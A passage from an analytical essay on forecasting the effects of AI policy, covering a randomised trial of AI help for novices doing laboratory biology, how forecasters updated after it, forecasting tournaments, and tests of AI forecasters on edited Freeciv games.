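| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

On cell culture, the forecasters were nearly right about the internet group but underestimated how much the models helped. On virus production, they greatly overestimated both groups, but the ratio they assumed, 1.5, was correct. Their main mistake was on cloning, where they expected the models to add 27 points and the models added nothing. The participants' chat logs suggest the models failed to help because cloning required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong.

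An overall forecast of 27% would not have revealed this. Forecasts for separate steps are worth collecting even when they are wrong, because researchers can then see which belief to correct. But the numbers behind each step are small, so the match on virus production may be luck.

The table also shows why forecasters can't multiply the success rates for separate steps. Of the people with language models, 5.2% finished all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Multiplying the three success rates gives 2.0% and 1.2%, which would make the models appear to help. The actual rates were higher than these because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others.

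Selection can bias a comparison even within a randomised trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among everyone in the trial, the difference fell just short of significance. If access to the models influenced who kept attending, the split between the two groups of regular attenders was no longer random. Each group had 64 people, which is mildly reassuring, but the groups could still contain different kinds of people.

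### What the trial says about safeguards

If a rule completely stopped novices from getting laboratory help from AI, the first group would be in the same position as the second. The trial therefore suggests that, for mid-2025 models, such a rule would have prevented few successes at this kind of work. The trial comes much closer to measuring a policy's effect than a test score does. But it didn't measure the effect of any actual safeguard, because no group used models with the safety classifiers switched on. It also didn't cover attackers who are already trained, or the later steps between making a virus and causing an epidemic.

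The measured effect also depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A forecaster who expected AI to help novices a great deal would have been right about this study but wrong about laboratory work, so a question about "uplift" has to specify the task.

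In a post on the website of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial writes that trials may underestimate what AI can do for people outside them, because participants need time to learn to use it and other companies later build better tools on top of it. For example, two-fifths of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

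The trial could add a group with safeguards switched on, and forecasters could predict how much difference the safeguards make. With success rates this low, the trial would have to be much larger. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 people in each group by the usual statistical standard. Testing individual tasks with success rates nearer one half, such as cell culture, would produce an answer sooner.

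### Predicted and observed updating

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, and 65 of the original 77 answered again. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time, so the downward shift is probably not due to chance.

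The size of the fall is less certain. According to a footnote, one chart starts from a median of 0.2% because it includes all 77 original respondents, but the main text gives 0.3% for that full group too. Whichever figure is right, leaving out a dozen people may move the median as much as the trial did.

Most of these people had predicted that more novices would succeed, so we would expect those who think laboratory skill matters to lower their forecasts. A stricter test compares each person's new forecast with what they had earlier said it would be. If people learn the trial result and nothing else relevant, their new forecasts should equal the P(Y | R) they gave earlier, where Y is the outbreak and R is that result. Someone who said "0.1% if fewer than a tenth succeed" should move to 0.1%, and someone who said that the trial wouldn't change their mind should keep their original forecast.

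Active Site wanted the survey to record such conditional forecasts in advance. The questions that Parry and colleagues describe are about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and only 5% succeeded without them, and 1.3% if half succeeded. The first condition is the closest to what happened in 2025. If the 0.3% comes from the first survey, the panel predicted that such a result would leave its forecast at about 0.3%, which is fairly close to the 0.2% it later gave.

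But Parry and colleagues don't say which survey these three figures come from. If they come from the second, the respondents already knew the 2025 result, so the figures weren't predictions. A poor result for 2026 models would also be more reassuring than the same result for 2025 models. And the medians could match even if every respondent moved in a way they hadn't predicted. So the published figures don't establish whether people updated as they said they would. Settling that would require comparing each person's conditional forecasts from the first survey with their new forecast from the second.

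The published median conditional forecasts are high compared with the overall ones, which raises a doubt about coherence. A coherent person's overall forecast is an average of their conditional ones, weighted by how likely they think each result is. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with language models to succeed in 2025, and presumably at least as many in 2026. The three conditional forecasts imply an outbreak risk of about 0.75% at a 27% success rate, but the median overall forecast was 0.3%. The gap is smaller if the conditional forecasts come from the second survey, whose respondents expected 7% to succeed in 2026. That rate implies a risk of about 0.34%, compared with their overall forecast of 0.2%. These are rough calculations from medians, so each person's forecasts may still have been coherent.

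One possible reason is that a question describing an alarming result makes people think harder about how an attack might happen, which raises their estimates whether or not the result is informative. This would also help explain why the 2025 biorisk survey's forecast conditional on a high virology test score was so much higher than the forecast a later panel made after AI had reached that score. If alarming conditions raise forecasts this way, conditional forecasts about emergency laws will be too high for a reason unrelated to selection.

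Even perfect updating would be little evidence of causal accuracy, because checking it only compares one belief with another. Suppose one expert thinks the main obstacle to an attack is laboratory skill and lowers their forecast from 0.3% to 0.1% after the trial. Another thinks it is finding people who want to attack and stays at 0.3%. Both respond as they had planned, and both are coherent, but they disagree about the effect of a law that made laboratory skills harder to acquire. The trial can't show which of them is right, because it measured skill and not outbreaks.

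Respondents disagreed less about the risk in the follow-up survey than before. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to respondents having seen each other's forecasts, and only the trial's results are new evidence about the world.

### Too slow on test scores

Shortly before forecasters overestimated the laboratory results, members of their profession had underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most experts expected the surveyed capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But AI had matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments by April 2025, and a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

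The two errors are compatible, because a model can answer an expert's precise question about a failed experiment without helping a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. But they bias a forecast of risk in opposite directions, so someone who made both could arrive at a reasonable number by accident. Their estimate of a safeguard's effect might still be poor, because that effect depends on whether the real limit is the model's ability, as measured by test scores, or people's practical skill.

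The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, gives a broader record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. AI scored much higher than most participants expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

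The participants overestimated progress on climate technology, however, so the results don't show that forecasters generally underestimate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors simple formulas.

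Both formulas would give the same forecast whether or not a new law passed, so they can predict next year's test scores well without containing any information about a law's effect. Matching a trend line's accuracy therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can judge interventions, and a forecaster who is slightly less accurate may still be good at judging them.

Estimates of effects still depend on forecasts of AI progress, which provide the weights in standardisation. Suppose (with invented effects) that a law cuts some risk by 2 points if AI advances quickly and by 0.1 points otherwise. The average reduction is about 0.28 points if the chance of fast progress is 9.7%, and about 0.57 if it is 24.6%. Two officials who agreed about the law's effect in each case but used these different forecasts would differ by a factor of two in their estimates of its benefit. The official who relied on the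 superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress would have been further from the truth.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five of them, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still almost five years too late on the measure the experts had agreed to predict.

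Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose view of long-term risk to trust. In the tournament, this accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, a little below the panel's 0.3%, but their answers covered a similarly wide range. Neither study gives much support for choosing forecasters by their accuracy on questions that resolve soon and then adopting their view of a pause.

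### Forecasts of other experiments

Social scientists have a much larger collection of forecasts about effects. Researchers post the design of an experiment on the Social Science Prediction Platform, and other people predict its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

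Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, as they did for the laboratory trial. But the average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect, so treatments that people expected to work better tended to do so. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, though academics did slightly better than others. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the same people tended to do well across different studies, so some people seem to be better than others at predicting effects.

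This is the best evidence that human judgement about effects is useful. It supports using forecasts to compare options more than it supports relying on the size of any one forecast. A record of 66 projects makes it possible to estimate a correction for consistent errors. For example, if forecasters consistently expected twice the effect that experiments found, one could halve their next forecast. No comparable record exists for AI laws, and a correction from social science might not apply to them. An experimenter can limit a treatment to a few hundred people, but after a national law passes, companies can move, rivals can react and other governments can copy it.

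Researchers, including Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues in a 2024 preprint, have also asked language models to predict the results of social-science experiments. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) disputes a common reason for trusting such predictions, which is that a model's simulated answers resemble those of real people. Suppose, for example, that 52% of people normally support a policy and 55% do after reading an argument for it. A model that answers 53% in both cases would look realistic because it is within two points each time, but it would predict no effect when the real effect is three points.

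### Worlds that run more than once

A third kind of test, between a trial on individuals and a real law, uses a simulated country. Researchers save the simulation's state, change one thing in a copy, and run both versions. With a real country, they cannot make many copies and randomly assign a law to half of them.

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services, ran a programme on counterfactual forecasts. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines these as statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, an analyst reviewing a past failure might claim that a different method would have prevented it. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, because nobody can rerun real history.

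These forecasts matter here because they concern what would have happened without the policy in the world that adopted it, which is missing from every conditional pair. FOCUS shows that organisers can score people's counterfactual forecasts on a large scale. IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to answer such questions, but its account gives no accuracy figures, and its own assurance is weak evidence that people are good at them. Analysts looking back also know how events turned out, unlike legislators considering a new law.

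Two 2026 studies test AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game about civilisations that expand, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give the forecaster a report on the game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. They distinguish P(Y | X), which they would estimate from how often events occur together across many games, from P(Y | do(X)), which they measure by editing a saved game and continuing it.

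The pilot studies tested two edits to a game, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models compared, forecasts that took the edit into account were on average closer to what happened in the edited game than the models' original forecasts. The improvements were modest, between 0.013 and 0.062.

As a further check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.165, close to its usual 0.169. With the real switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. They take this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It doesn't show that the response was right. But the edited game may have been harder to predict, so the model could have adjusted in the right direction and still scored badly.

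Lee and colleagues call these interventions demonstrations. Humans have hardly been tested. Ten people answered 24 ordinary questions about the game, none involving an intervention, and their average forecast did no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) run a larger test with 475 game worlds and eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5, which made the forecasts about the pause. They edit the games in eleven ways, such as changing a civilisation's treasury or its attitude towards a neighbour. They run each saved game with no edit, with the real edit and with a placebo, which is an edit with a negligible effect or none that matters to the question.

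Their main measure of accuracy is called capture. If d is the true effect on some quantity and d̂ is the predicted effect,

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

A perfect forecaster has a capture score of 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If two edits have true effects of +10 and −10 and a model predicts +30 and −30, it gets both directions right. But its absolute errors total 40, while the absolute true effects total 20, so its capture is 1 − 40/20 = −1. Predicting more than twice the true effect scores worse than predicting no effect.

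Most of the models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main version of the test, nine of the eleven had a capture score below −0.3, so a forecaster who ignored every edit would have scored higher. They moved their forecasts as much for placebos as for real edits. Models that were better at ordinary forecasts in the game were not reliably better at forecasting the results of interventions, which is direct evidence that a good record on P(Y) doesn't establish skill at P(Y | do(A)).

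Capture rose to +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave one model software tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Chance events limit even an ideal forecaster to about +0.39. A person forecasting the effect of an AI law has no rulebook and no record of similar worlds, so the low scores without this help are probably the better comparison.

The placebo is worth copying in surveys about AI policy. Organisers could ask about both a pause and a law that only renames the agency responsible for AI, and tell respondents to treat both laws as imposed. If the renaming shifts forecast risk by 2 points, a 3-point shift for the pause means very little. This would require one extra question and would also show how much of a shift comes merely from telling people that Congress has acted.

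### The missing test

In the laboratory trial, researchers used a lottery to decide who got language models, and in Freeciv the researchers edited the games. The forecasters therefore never had to separate a treatment's effect from the reasons someone would choose it. A forecast about an AI law requires separating the two, and none of these studies tests whether people or AI systems can do it. They also don't test whether anyone can predict how a national law changes the chance of a rare disaster.

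A simulation could test the first of these abilities. Suppose civilisations in a game usually build walls only when an enemy is about to attack. Across many games (the figures are invented), 40% of those that build walls lose a city, compared with 15% of those that don't. The researchers then save games before the decision and run each one both with and without walls. With walls, 12% lose a city, and without them 20% do. A forecaster who understands the effect of walls should answer 40% and 15% to the conditional questions, then 12% and 20% when the researchers impose the choice. A forecaster who gives 40% and 15% both times knows the game well but would wrongly advise against building walls.

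Lee and colleagues already describe both kinds of question, but they haven't yet released the collection of games needed for the first kind. Human forecasters could take the same test. If the organisers told only half of them to ignore the reasons for building walls, comparing the two groups' scores would also show whether that instruction works, which the economists' survey couldn't show.
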